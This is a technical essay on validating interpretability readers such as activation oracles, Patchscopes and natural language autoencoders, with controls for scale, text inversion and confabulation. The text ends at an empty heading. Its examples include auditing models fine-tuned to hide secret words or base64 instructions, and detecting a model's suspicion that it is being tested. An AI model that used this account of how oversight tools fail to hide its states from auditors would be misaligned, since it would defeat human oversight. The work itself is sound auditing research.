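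Neither of the team's measures was reliable alone, so they rescaled both to a common range and took a weighted difference. This combination put the best scale among its top three much more often. Llama 70B then judged whether the explanations matched labels that GPT-3.5 had written for the same features. Agreement was about 51 per cent when Llama was given all 32 explanations and 54 per cent when it was given only the top three. The full list includes those three, so it has at least as many correct explanations, and the extra wrong ones presumably made its judgments less accurate.

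The researchers also checked by hand 100 features on which the judge had found no agreement. In 5 or 10 of them, depending on how strictly they marked, the model had produced a correct explanation that was missing from the top three. They did not test a wrong direction, such as another feature's, at the same 32 scales. That test would show how much of the 51 per cent comes from explanations vague enough to fit many labels.

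The second prompt makes failure easier to recognise. It asks the model to repeat "X" four times, and when the injection fails, the model usually writes a blank or the word "repeat", probably copied from the prompt. A recognisable default answer is useful in any dose-response experiment because the researcher can see at which strength the answer changes.

### Readers trained at each strength

Later feature verbalizers train the reader, which makes them less sensitive to scale. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the upper layers of Gemma 3 27B on 48,000 pairs of features and explanations. It adds the feature's direction to the activations at the last four tokens of the prompt, at a strength of α times the average length of those activations. By default, α is 0.2. The score is the percentage of explanations that a judge model accepts as matching an existing label.

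| Strength α | 1,000 features from the whole dictionary | 200 early features with the most reliable labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9 | 44.5 |
| 0.1 | 50.6 | 78.5 |
| 0.2 | 52.3 | 80.5 |
| 0.6 | 53.6 | 81.0 |
| 1.0 | 52.7 | 80.5 |

Each row of the table describes a different reader, which Meng and colleagues trained and tested at that row's strength. The table therefore shows how well a reader can learn at each strength, not how one reader responds when the strength changes, although the results look like the curve of a reader that uses its vector.

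The table also has no row for α = 0. Without training, the model scored 1.6 and 2.5 per cent on the two sets, but these scores can't stand in for that row, because training also teaches a reader what labels usually look like and the judge accepts any strong association. The 44.5 per cent at α = 0.01 could therefore come from a faint signal or from guesses based on typical labels. Training a reader with nothing injected would distinguish the two, much as the noise-trained model did in the EEG study.

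A smaller experiment in the same paper changes the injection strength while keeping the reader fixed. Meng and colleagues injected two directions together with a total strength of 0.2, so each had a strength of 0.1, half the usual. In the examples they selected, the default reader combined the two, turning "river names and descriptions" and "overflowing" into "river overflow". At least in these examples, a reader trained at 0.2 could still use directions injected at 0.1.

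They also reversed the sign of α, which keeps the vector's length the same but points it the opposite way. The readout "lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" became "dates and years". These cases are also hand-picked, but a reader that responded only to the injection's strength would not have changed its readout this way.

### Constant length and matched length

Natural language autoencoders scale every injected vector to the same length, much longer than a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues hypothesise that a vector this long passes through the reader's early layers nearly unchanged and reaches the depth where the weights can interpret it.

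The arithmetic of the residual stream supports this. Most current models rescale the list at each position before a module processes it, so the next layer's modules receive the same input at that position whether the vector has length 5 or length 50. The difference appears in the sum. If the layer adds an unrelated vector of length 10, the cosine between the result and the original vector is

5/√(5² + 10²) = 0.45 for the short vector, and 50/√(50² + 10²) = 0.98 for the long one.

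After one layer, the long vector is almost intact, while the layer's own output dominates the short one.

To choose the vector's length, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained two readers at each scale they tested, one on activations paired with the correct summaries and the other on randomised pairs. The second reader can learn what summaries look like in general, but not which summary belongs to which vector. They chose the scale with the largest gap between the two final training losses. For example, a loss of 2.0 with random pairs and 1.6 with correct ones would mean that the vectors lowered the loss by 0.4 at that scale. If both losses were 2.0, the reader would have learned nothing specific from the vectors.

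They call the measure imperfect because a longer vector can substantially change the loss before training starts. But it takes little compute, and the best scale was reasonably stable across models. They did not adjust the scale again during reinforcement learning, and suggest that future versions learn a transformation of the vector instead of using a fixed scale.

In Activation Oracles, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues scale each vector to the length of the activation at the placeholder, so the relative strength is always 1. They do this so that vectors from different layers, differences between models, and autoencoder features can all be injected at a consistent strength without calibrating each source. Separately, they add the vector to the activation rather than replacing it, to stop the runaway growth of the reader's own activations in training.

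A relative strength of 1 may be too low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested multiplying the matched vector by different factors and included a factor of 2 in its final recipe. Doubling the strength raised the overall benchmark score only slightly, but raised the hallucination score from 79 to 85 per cent (higher is better). The hallucination score averages four tests of whether the oracle avoids obviously wrong claims, identifies the subject of the problem, notices missing information and predicts the numbers in a calculation.

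With addition, the cosine between the sum and the injected vector is α/√(1 + α²) if the vector is perpendicular to the placeholder's own activation. Doubling α from 1 to 2 raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.89, so the placeholder's activation makes up much less of the total. The researchers suggest that a longer vector may also help because a language model tends to give its input tokens roughly equal weight, and a whole answer rarely depends on one of them. The extra length may help to overcome that tendency.

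If an oracle's false claims came from its prior and the injected vector displaced that prior, we would expect fewer false claims at higher injection strengths. But the improvement comes from comparing separately trained oracles, as in the work by Meng and colleagues. A better test would raise the injection strength in steps within one trained oracle, using each item's own vector and then another item's.

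The same researchers report that every Qwen3 8B run with the autoencoders' style of injection did significantly worse than norm-matched addition. They did not run a formal ablation, and the two styles differ in layer, rule and length, so any of these could be the cause.

### Amplifying a near-empty difference

Norm-matching discards the vector's length, which is a serious drawback when the vector is the difference between two models' activations. Auditors use such differences to find out what fine-tuning changed. They run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract one activation from the other. If fine-tuning changed almost nothing, the difference is very short, and its length is the clearest sign of that.

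Suppose the activation at the placeholder has length 50. Injection multiplies a difference δ by 50/‖δ‖, so a difference of length 50 is unchanged and one of length 0.5 becomes 100 times as long. Suppose also that both differences contain a rounding error of length 0.4, perpendicular to the real content.

| | Short difference | Long difference |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 0.5 | 50 |
| Real content | 0.3 | just under 50 |
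| Rounding error | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Multiplier | 100 | 1 |
| Real content after matching | 30 | just under 50 |
| Rounding error after matching | 40 | 0.4 |

The reader receives a vector of length 50 both times, so the vector's strength doesn't indicate that one of the two is mostly error. Readers almost always produce an answer, so this one will probably describe the error as fluently as anything else.

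Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle differences of this kind. The fine-tuned models had learned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement for extreme sports. They took the differences over the first ten tokens of a harmless request for a joke and asked the oracle, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent that received ten of the oracle's answers scored about 2 out of 5 on average, which means it roughly identified the subject of the fine-tuning. The oracle had not been trained on differences and needed no tuning for the task.

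The corresponding control is a difference between two models or runs that should not differ in the relevant way. It is norm-matched in the same way, so it is also injected at full strength.

| Control difference | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| One model run twice on the same text, with different batch sizes or numerical precision | Descriptions of rounding error |
| Two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds | Descriptions of random drift in training |
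| The original model and a copy fine-tuned on varied chat data | Descriptions that fit fine-tuning in general |

If the oracle mentions risky investments for any of these controls, the same answer for the financial-advice model is much weaker evidence. The first control works only when the two runs differ slightly, because identical runs give a difference of zero, which can't be rescaled to match a norm. Reporting the length of every difference relative to the activations would also help and takes no extra work. Researchers could also multiply all the differences by one common factor. The short difference in the example would then be injected at a hundredth of the strength of the long one, and a tool that uses its vector should give its default answer.

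*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports results that come close to the third control. Its method, the *Activation Difference Lens*, averages the activation differences over 10,000 samples of web text at each of the first five token positions. It rescales the averages to the length of a normal activation, then interprets them with a version of Patchscopes that lists likely tokens and with steering, which adds the averaged difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes.

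For models trained on a narrow subject, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to that subject. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, so rescaling alone does not make every difference look meaningful. However, relevant tokens are also harder to define for chat training, because it has no single subject.

The team also varied how narrow the training data were by adding increasing amounts of ordinary web text to 40,000 documents about a set of false facts. Adding one web document for every ten of these reduced the traces considerably, and for Llama 3.2 1B they fell to the baseline. Because the lens gives every difference the same length, this decline must reflect what the differences contained. But Llama had also learned the false facts less well.

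### Keeping the scale that looks best

The Activation Difference Lens also shows how searching for a good scale can go wrong. For the Patchscopes part, Minder and colleagues try 30 scales from 0.5 to 200. GPT-5 mini compares the token lists in batches of ten and picks the list with the largest set of related tokens from each batch. It then compares the winning lists in a final round.

For steering, they search for the highest strength that keeps at least 8 of 10 generated texts coherent. The first search takes ten steps, or 100 texts. They then run shorter searches on two more prompts and average the results. Karvonen and colleagues observe that the lens works best when it pushes the model close to incoherence. Steered this way, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke by talking about high-growth stocks and tripling the risk.

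Choosing a scale for coherence is less dangerous than choosing it for correctness, because the search does not reward the right subject directly. It still favours lists that look meaningful. If a meaningless vector gave a convincing list 5 per cent of the time at any one scale, the chance of at least one such list in 30 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

or 79 per cent. Neighbouring scales give similar lists, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5 per cent. A person who tries several scales by hand and keeps the most interesting readout does the same thing, usually without recording the number of attempts.

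The researcher should run the same search on the control vectors, with all 30 scales and the same grader, and should not tell the grader which vectors are real. The researcher then compares the winning list for the real difference with those for the controls.

Minder and colleagues already have a good candidate for the control vector. In a separate test, they measured how much the fine-tuned model depends on the difference direction by replacing that part of its activations with the original model's. For comparison, they did the same with directions that should not matter, each the difference between the activations at two random token positions in chat data. They chose these over random vectors, which may point in directions that the rest of the model barely uses, making any effect trivially small. The average effect of 64 such differences was close to zero, apart from some general disruption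 in Gemma 3 1B. In the lens itself, these vectors would show how often the search finds a coherent list in a difference that has nothing to do with fine-tuning.

The paper mainly compares auditing agents with and without the lens. An agent with the lens's output and up to five interactions with the models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of them. An agent without the lens did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 interactions. This is good evidence that the lens helps an auditor. To measure what the search contributes, a third agent should receive the best-looking output for a control difference.

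Publishing the readouts at every scale would help too. In the work on self-explaining features, good explanations appeared within a range of scales, with contradictions below that range and generic phrases above it. A subject that appears at several neighbouring scales is more convincing than one that appears at only one of 30.

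## Why a reader that passes may still say nothing new about the target

A reader can pass every control described so far and still report nothing beyond what an auditor could learn from the target's input text. If a reader answers "basketball" when given the vector from "LeBron James", the target may have retrieved the sport and the vector may have contained it, or the vector may have contained only the name and the reader supplied the sport. If the name came at the end of a sentence about a basketball game, the reader may also have recovered part of that sentence, which is text inversion.

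All three routes pass through the vector. Removing it, or replacing it with zeros or noise, makes the reader fall back on its prior whichever route it was using. Injecting a tennis player's vector leads to "tennis" by any of the three routes. Unlike a matched-token swap, which keeps the words under the vector the same, these controls change the text and the target's internal state together, so they can't show which of the two supplied the answer.

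A text-only baseline helps, because it lets the researcher split the gain over a control into two parts:

acc(vector) − acc(control) = [acc(vector) − acc(text)] + [acc(text) − acc(control)]

Suppose the reader's accuracy is 0.64 with the vector and 0.05 without it, and a text-only model's accuracy on the same items is also 0.64. The vector improved the reader's accuracy by 0.59, but information in the text could account for all of that gain.

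If the vector and text scores are equal, the text was enough to answer the questions, but the reader may still have taken its answers from the target's own knowledge. If the vector score is higher, the vector may have added something, or the text-only model may have scored lower for another reason, such as giving long-winded answers.

### Six sets of facts

Li and colleagues ran this comparison on questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate Patchscopes and LatentQA. Each item pairs a short text about a subject with a question that asks for a further fact, such as the currency of a country. Llama 3.1 8B served as target and reader, and it also answered the questions from the text alone. An output counted as correct if the expected answer appeared anywhere in its first 20 tokens. The readers' scores are averages over the target's layers 1 to 15.

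| Question | Items | Text alone | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 128 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| A dish's country | 36 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 176 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
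| Average of the six | | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

Averaged across tasks, LatentQA did no better than a model that had only the text, and Patchscopes did much worse. But this average gives 36 questions about dishes the same weight as 1,344 about athletes' positions. LatentQA did significantly better than the text-only model on both athlete tasks, which make up two thirds of the questions. If every question had equal weight, LatentQA would score 0.71 and the text-only model 0.66.

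That advantage may come from the scoring. The text-only model is a chat model and often hadn't reached its answer by the twentieth token, whereas the LatentQA reader had been trained to answer briefly. The advantage also disappears when Ministral 8B is both target and reader. The text alone averaged 0.68, LatentQA 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27, and it stays ahead of LatentQA when every item counts equally.

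The readouts sometimes show that the reader has recovered the text. The LatentQA reader gave New Zealand's official currency as the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, from a fragment about "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". When asked for the country connected with a battalion that "conceded Pho Lai to the VPA", it repeated those words and ran out of tokens before naming a country.

### Answering from reconstructed text

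The last column of the table comes from a direct test of text inversion. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the target's layer-15 activations. They then applied this copy to the fact questions, which it had not seen in training, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama that received no activations.

Reconstructed from the activations of every token, the text matched the original almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. The ordinary Llama therefore did as well with the reconstruction as with the original text. The activations held enough of the input to answer these questions, so a LatentQA reader could reach its score without learning anything else about the target.

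Patchscopes receives only one activation, and reconstruction from a single vector was much poorer. The best model, T5-Base, is an older and much smaller language model and scored 13 BLEU. It turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a similar phrase about the Emirates Stadium. Llama still averaged 0.31 when it answered from such reconstructions, while Patchscopes averaged 0.10 when the researchers injected the same layer-15 vectors at a single layer of the reader. The 0.38 for Patchscopes in the table comes from trying every layer of the reader.

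A reconstruction could in principle contain information besides the input, such as a fact the target had retrieved. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because the training rewards exact copying. The experiment shows that text inversion is sufficient for these tasks, but it can't show that the readers work this way. They may have used more than text inversion on the athlete questions, where LatentQA scored higher than either text-only run.

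### People who do not exist

A cleaner test needs a target trained on facts that the reader was not trained on. Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to write 500 biographies and interviews for each person, then fine-tuned the target, but not the readers, on these texts. They then ran the target on a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked the reader about that person.

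There are three versions. In the original, the attributes suit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The shuffled version reassigns the same attributes among the names, so he becomes a skier from France. In the fantasy version, everything is invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The scores below are averages over the six attributes.

| What the target learned | Text alone | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
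|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the name | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Invented attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original version, LatentQA scored more than twice as high as the text-only model, which looks like evidence that it reads the target. On the invented facts, both readers scored zero for every attribute, although the target could supply those facts with 50 to 92 per cent accuracy when asked to complete a sentence.

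The zeros are consistent with a reader limited to its own knowledge, but they could also mean that the vector didn't contain the facts or that the reader couldn't produce a word it had never seen, such as "Zephyrball". The shuffled version avoids the vocabulary problem by using words familiar to any language model, such as "France" and "skiing", and LatentQA still scored only 0.04.

When LatentQA read the target trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the country that target had learned 3 per cent of the time and the country on the original list, which suits the name, 94 per cent of the time. For example, it inferred Pakistan from the name "Mohammad Aziz", although the target had learned France. A shuffled control would have made this reader look excellent, because substituting another person's vector would have changed its guess.

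Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the reader has learned facts that the target has not. They made a larger fantasy world of 200 people, with at most ten possible values for each attribute, and trained the reader on 160 of those people. On people left out of the reader's training, LatentQA averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35 when the target had also been trained on this world, and 0.27 and 0.37 when the target was an ordinary Llama that had not. Training the target therefore made no visible difference, although a faithful reader should have scored zero with the ordinary Llama. Part of both scores is probably guesswork, since a reader that has learned the ten possible countries will guess the right one about one time in ten.

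A separate experiment with Patchscopes supports the same conclusion. The prompt asks for a description of a person, and the vector comes from one of the target's first ten layers. With an ordinary Llama as the reader, accuracy on the shuffled attributes was 1 to 3 per cent, whether or not the target had learned them. When both models had learned them, accuracy was 19 to 35 per cent. The paper doesn't report a result for a reader that had learned the attributes and a target that had not, which would show whether the reader's knowledge alone was enough.

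The question can supply the answer too. When the researchers added that the official currency "must be the Shekel", the LatentQA reader's answer agreed, although the vectors came from the text about the New Zealand coin. When they suggested more tentatively that it might be the forint, the reader's answer corrected the mistake and named the New Zealand dollar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that natural language autoencoders have an advantage because their fixed prompt contains no specific question to guess from. But a reader with a fixed prompt can still recognise a name and add facts learned in training.

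### One right answer in 32 attempts

Patchscopes scored 0.12 on the shuffled attributes, and LatentQA scored 0.04. Most of the Patchscopes score comes from favourite sports (0.24) and board games (0.27), and the way researchers count successes can explain it.

The usual Patchscopes evaluation counts an answer as correct if the output from any layer is correct, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. A reader that guesses correctly 1 per cent of the time would score 27.5 per cent if its 32 guesses were independent. Outputs from neighbouring layers are often similar, so the real inflation is smaller. It is largest for attributes like sports, where a few answers are common.

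Li and colleagues imitated this scoring without any activations. They asked an ordinary Llama each question 32 times with different random seeds and counted the question as correct if any answer was right.

| Attribute | Patchscopes, any of 32 layers | No activations, any of 32 samples | LatentQA, one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Music genre | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
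| Sport | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Board game | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Every method in the table scored 0.03 or less on food and drink. Patchscopes keeps a small lead over the repeated guesses, which the researchers attribute to the chat model's longer answers. The vector may also have contributed a little, but these results don't show that it did. A fair text-only baseline for Patchscopes needs the same number of attempts. The baseline's 0.64 in the table of six tasks came from a single attempt, so that comparison favoured Patchscopes.

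Two further details make Patchscopes scores hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues reran the six fact tasks one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average score rose from 0.38 to 0.49, a larger change than many papers report as an improvement. With Ministral, Patchscopes scored slightly above zero on the invented facts, but only because the correct answer happened to occur inside a longer word.

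### Secrets that are not in the text

The obvious way to address text inversion is to ask for something the text doesn't contain, as the Taboo game does. Karvonen and colleagues report 21 per cent for their Activation Oracle, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. They chose between their two question wordings on a separate set of prompts, so the choice should not have inflated the result much.

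This answers both objections for Taboo, because neither the prompt nor the oracle's own weights reveal the secret. A reader without the vector can't average more than 5 per cent, so most of the 21 per cent must come from what fine-tuning added to the activations. The 4 per cent is a less useful comparison because it is below what a reader could get by naming the same secret word every time, and so mainly reflects how badly the earlier methods did.

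The Secret Side Constraint test, another of the three secret-keeping tests, is weaker evidence. The target receives a hidden instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, and follows it without revealing it. The oracle scored 59 per cent, and the best earlier internal method scored 52. The prompt contains the instruction in encoded form, although Karvonen and colleagues say the secrets can't be recovered from the prompt alone. A text-only model that can decode base64 might find the instruction, and so might an oracle that recovered the encoded text.

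A second response is to keep the text the same and change the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* presents its results on models that hide "moon", "ship" or "snow" as an answer to text inversion. Its overall hit rates include positions in the target's replies, which may contain hints. The relevant comparison is limited to the chat template and the user's message, which are the same for all three models built on a given base. At those positions, the model's own word appeared in the readouts 12 to 25 per cent of the time, and another model's word no more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

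A reader that worked only from the text would have given the same answers for all three models. The reader's own knowledge can't explain the difference either, since the same reader read all three. The difference is stronger evidence than the Taboo score alone because it needs no assumption about how often a reader would guess "moon". But it covers only three words and doesn't show whether the target uses the information at those positions.

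Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a different kind of evidence, about whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. They built a vector for this suspicion from the difference between two prompts, one of which told the model it was being tested. Adding the vector to the target's activations made the readouts mention evaluation more often on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. This held even on exam questions where the target never voiced suspicion.

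The researchers added the concept to the activations and left the prompts unchanged, so the prompts can't explain the shift in the readouts. But the reader may only have detected what they added. The result shows that the reader can report such a state when it is present, but it is weaker evidence that the unmodified model was in that state. In a related test, they rewrote the evaluation prompts to look more realistic, and mentions of evaluation fell or stayed the same. A model that read only the prompts might have shown the same pattern, because the rewriting also changed the text.

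### Good reconstruction from false statements

An autoencoder's readout can depend closely on the vector and still be mostly false. The usual score for autoencoders is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always predicting the mean activation.

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is a strong test of whether the readouts depend on the activations. Suppose a reconstructor has an FVE of 0.7 and makes the best possible guess from each readout. The variance of its guesses is then 0.7 times the variance of the activations. If a researcher gave it the readout of another item each time, the mismatched guesses would add that variance to the error from always answering with the mean. The error would be 1.7 times as large, and the FVE would fall to 1 − 1.7 = −0.7. That drop would clearly show that the readouts carry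 information about their own activations, but it would not show whether a person who reads them learns anything true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the false statements in their readouts confabulations. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare readouts with the text behind each activation, and found that statements about themes were more often true than those about named people or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a readout may correctly identify the subject as the records of the Joseon dynasty but name a source that the passage doesn't mention. Even false statements were usually related to the subject. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

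Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the FVE, so the readouts identified their vectors much better, but the rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the reader's output became garbled as the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could be used to identify false statements in a readout, since deleting a false statement should harm the reconstruction less than deleting a true one. They found this difference on average, but it was too noisy to judge single statements. False statements related to the subject also mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. The wrong king from the right dynasty, for example, may still help the reconstructor by indicating the dynasty.

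A 2026 experiment tested how true an autoencoder's descriptions must be for it to reconstruct activations well. Researchers used Anthropic's released code to train two autoencoders for Qwen2.5 7B. They started one, as usual, on Claude's descriptions of the text behind each activation. They started the other on descriptions for which they told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. Claude wrote, for example, that the craft in an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then trained both with the same reinforcement learning, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the autoencoders' statements about 1,000 new texts.

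| | Usual start | Implausible start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the implausible start reconstructed activations almost as well as the one with the usual start, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction. It also narrowed the gap in plausibility, but mainly because the statements from the autoencoder with the usual start became less plausible. The researchers avoid the word "false" because a statement that is wrong about the text might conceivably describe the target's processing, but an auditor would have no way to tell whether it does.

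A few true words may account for much of the reconstruction. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make things up, and both autoencoders continued to do so. Another autoencoder, trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which deals with the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements could also help if they are consistent, because the reconstructor could then learn which errors go with which subjects.

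Reinforcement learning can remove some of what the initial text introduces. In another version, the researchers added a sentence to each of Claude's descriptions saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and reinforcement learning removed it entirely within 100 steps. The sentence was the same every time, so it couldn't help tell one activation from another. Training creates little pressure to remove a false statement that varies with the text, because such a statement can help distinguish activations.

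Qwen2.5 7B is a small model, and readouts for larger models are true more often. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of statements about themes were true, compared with 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details. Yet its autoencoder had a lower FVE, 0.61, than either Qwen autoencoder. FVE therefore can't be used to tell which of two readers makes true statements more often.

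### Predicting what an edit will do

Most cases where readers found something absent from the text involve models that researchers had trained to hide it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation tools also help explain the behaviour of ordinary models, using a text-only baseline throughout.

Their test starts with unexpected behaviour in real conversations. In one, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. An investigating model edited the prompt in various ways and sampled 30 new responses to each version. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names but in only 1 of 30 when the inputs were named "a" and "b", so the original names had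 caused the mistake.

Each test item describes the behaviour and one edit, and the predictor estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers kept edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points as true cases and edits that had changed it by at most 15 points as false cases. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, always saw the transcript. In some runs it could also call an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

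The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. The tools changed the AUROC by the following amounts on 1,294 items for Gemma 3 27B.

| Tool | Change in AUROC, main setting | Range over all settings |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | −0.005 | −0.005 to −0.001 |
| Natural language autoencoder | −0.012 | −0.012 to −0.006 |
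| Sparse autoencoder | −0.005 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

Every 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. The result was the same with Qwen3 8B as the target, and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's readout at every token, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens, but that did not help either.

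The tools did affect the predictions. In the randomNum case, the autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor see that the names caused the behaviour. But cases where a readout missed the relevant information or misled the predictor cancelled out such successes. The readouts usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but they rarely connected the two. The autoencoder's readouts explicitly stated a cause and its effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

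This experiment measures how much a tool adds to a strong model's reading of the transcript, not how well the tool reads its vectors. An oracle could describe every activation correctly and still score zero if Opus 4.8 had already inferred the same things from the text. The test also favours the text because the researchers established each cause by editing the prompt, so the predictor can see every cause and only its importance is hidden. In the Taboo game, by contrast, the auditor can look for a word that appears nowhere in the prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why similar tools did well there.

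The best achievable score is unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work on Anthropic's alignment blog, adds that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Anthropic's audits more often concern what a model believed, for instance whether it knew it was concealing something. An activation might represent such a belief more clearly than it represents the cause of a coding mistake. But no one can check readouts of beliefs against a known answer, so failure on the questions that do have one is discouraging.

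Defenders of these tools often say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used readouts to explain a behaviour. In one, Claude answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training predated the autoencoder paper, and asked for five hypotheses. Both models included the published explanation among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts for every case, and in all 10 for most cases.

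Even if the transcript already suggests five plausible causes, a readout that singles out one of them could save an auditor work. To know whether it did, the auditor needs a record of what the transcript alone suggested. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most of the case studies in the safety reports that accompany new models don't compare the readout with what the transcript alone suggests.

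## Why a reader that fails may still be facing a vector that holds the answer

An oracle that answers "secret" for both the "gold" model's vector and the "moon" model's has failed the shuffled control. The vector may still contain the word, with the oracle unable to report it. Or the vector may have made "gold" a much more likely answer without the oracle writing it, in which case a score based on written answers wouldn't reflect the change.

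### What a positive control and a probe can rule out

In a positive control, the researcher knows the vector carries the answer, so a working reader should report it. If the reader fails, the problem is in the reader, the question, the injection or the scoring, and its failure on the real items is no evidence that their vectors lack the answer. The control assumes the known answer is similar to the one under investigation, but a reader that can report a word the target has just written may still be unable to report a suspicion the target never wrote down.

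A linear probe leaves the reader out altogether. The researcher takes the same vectors, labels them with the known answers and trains a classifier of the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

where p is the probability that the label is "yes", v is the vector, and w and b are the weights and constant that training adjusts. If the probe predicts the labels of vectors left out of its training, those vectors hold something that goes with the label.

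Probes need labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown secret doesn't have. They can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the answer. Because each vector has several thousand entries, a probe can usually fit any labelling of a few hundred examples perfectly, so a high score on the training data is almost no evidence that the vector holds the answer. A low score on new data is ambiguous too. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that the information may be missing, or a linear classifier may be unable to access it.

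| Positive control | Probe on new vectors | Likely reason for the reader's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | The reader, the question or the set-up |
| Fails | Fails | Undecided |
| Passes | Succeeds | The reader can't report this kind of content, or the scoring hides it |
| Passes | Fails | The vectors lack the information, or hold it in a form a linear probe misses |

Training can often close the gap between a reader and a probe. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes quite consistently but never significantly beat them.

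### A question that fails its own positive control

*Committed Before Reasoning* asks Qwen3 8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model nearly always recommends walking. The comparison of question wordings described earlier was the paper's positive control, because the activations came from text that included the recommendation. A third wording, which named both options, did best.

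| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

A researcher who used only the first wording could have concluded that the activations contained no information about an answer the target had just written. The paper conjectures that questions with two options are close to the oracle's training data, while open requests to predict an answer are unlike it. A positive control therefore validates the oracle only for the wording used in that control.

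Naming the options lets the oracle score by guessing. All 16 recommendations were "walk", so an oracle that always chose "walk" would have been right every time, and one that chose at random would have got 11 or more about one time in ten. The paper checked for this by asking the same question about unrelated text, such as recipes and arithmetic. The oracle chose "drive" in 19 of 23 clear answers, or 83 per cent. At that rate it would have said "walk" about 3 times in 16, so its score of 11 is convincing evidence that it was not just guessing.

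The same default makes "drive" answers almost useless as evidence. The target recommended driving in six runs, and the oracle got three of them right, which doesn't show that it can detect "drive".

### An oracle that answers "No" to everything

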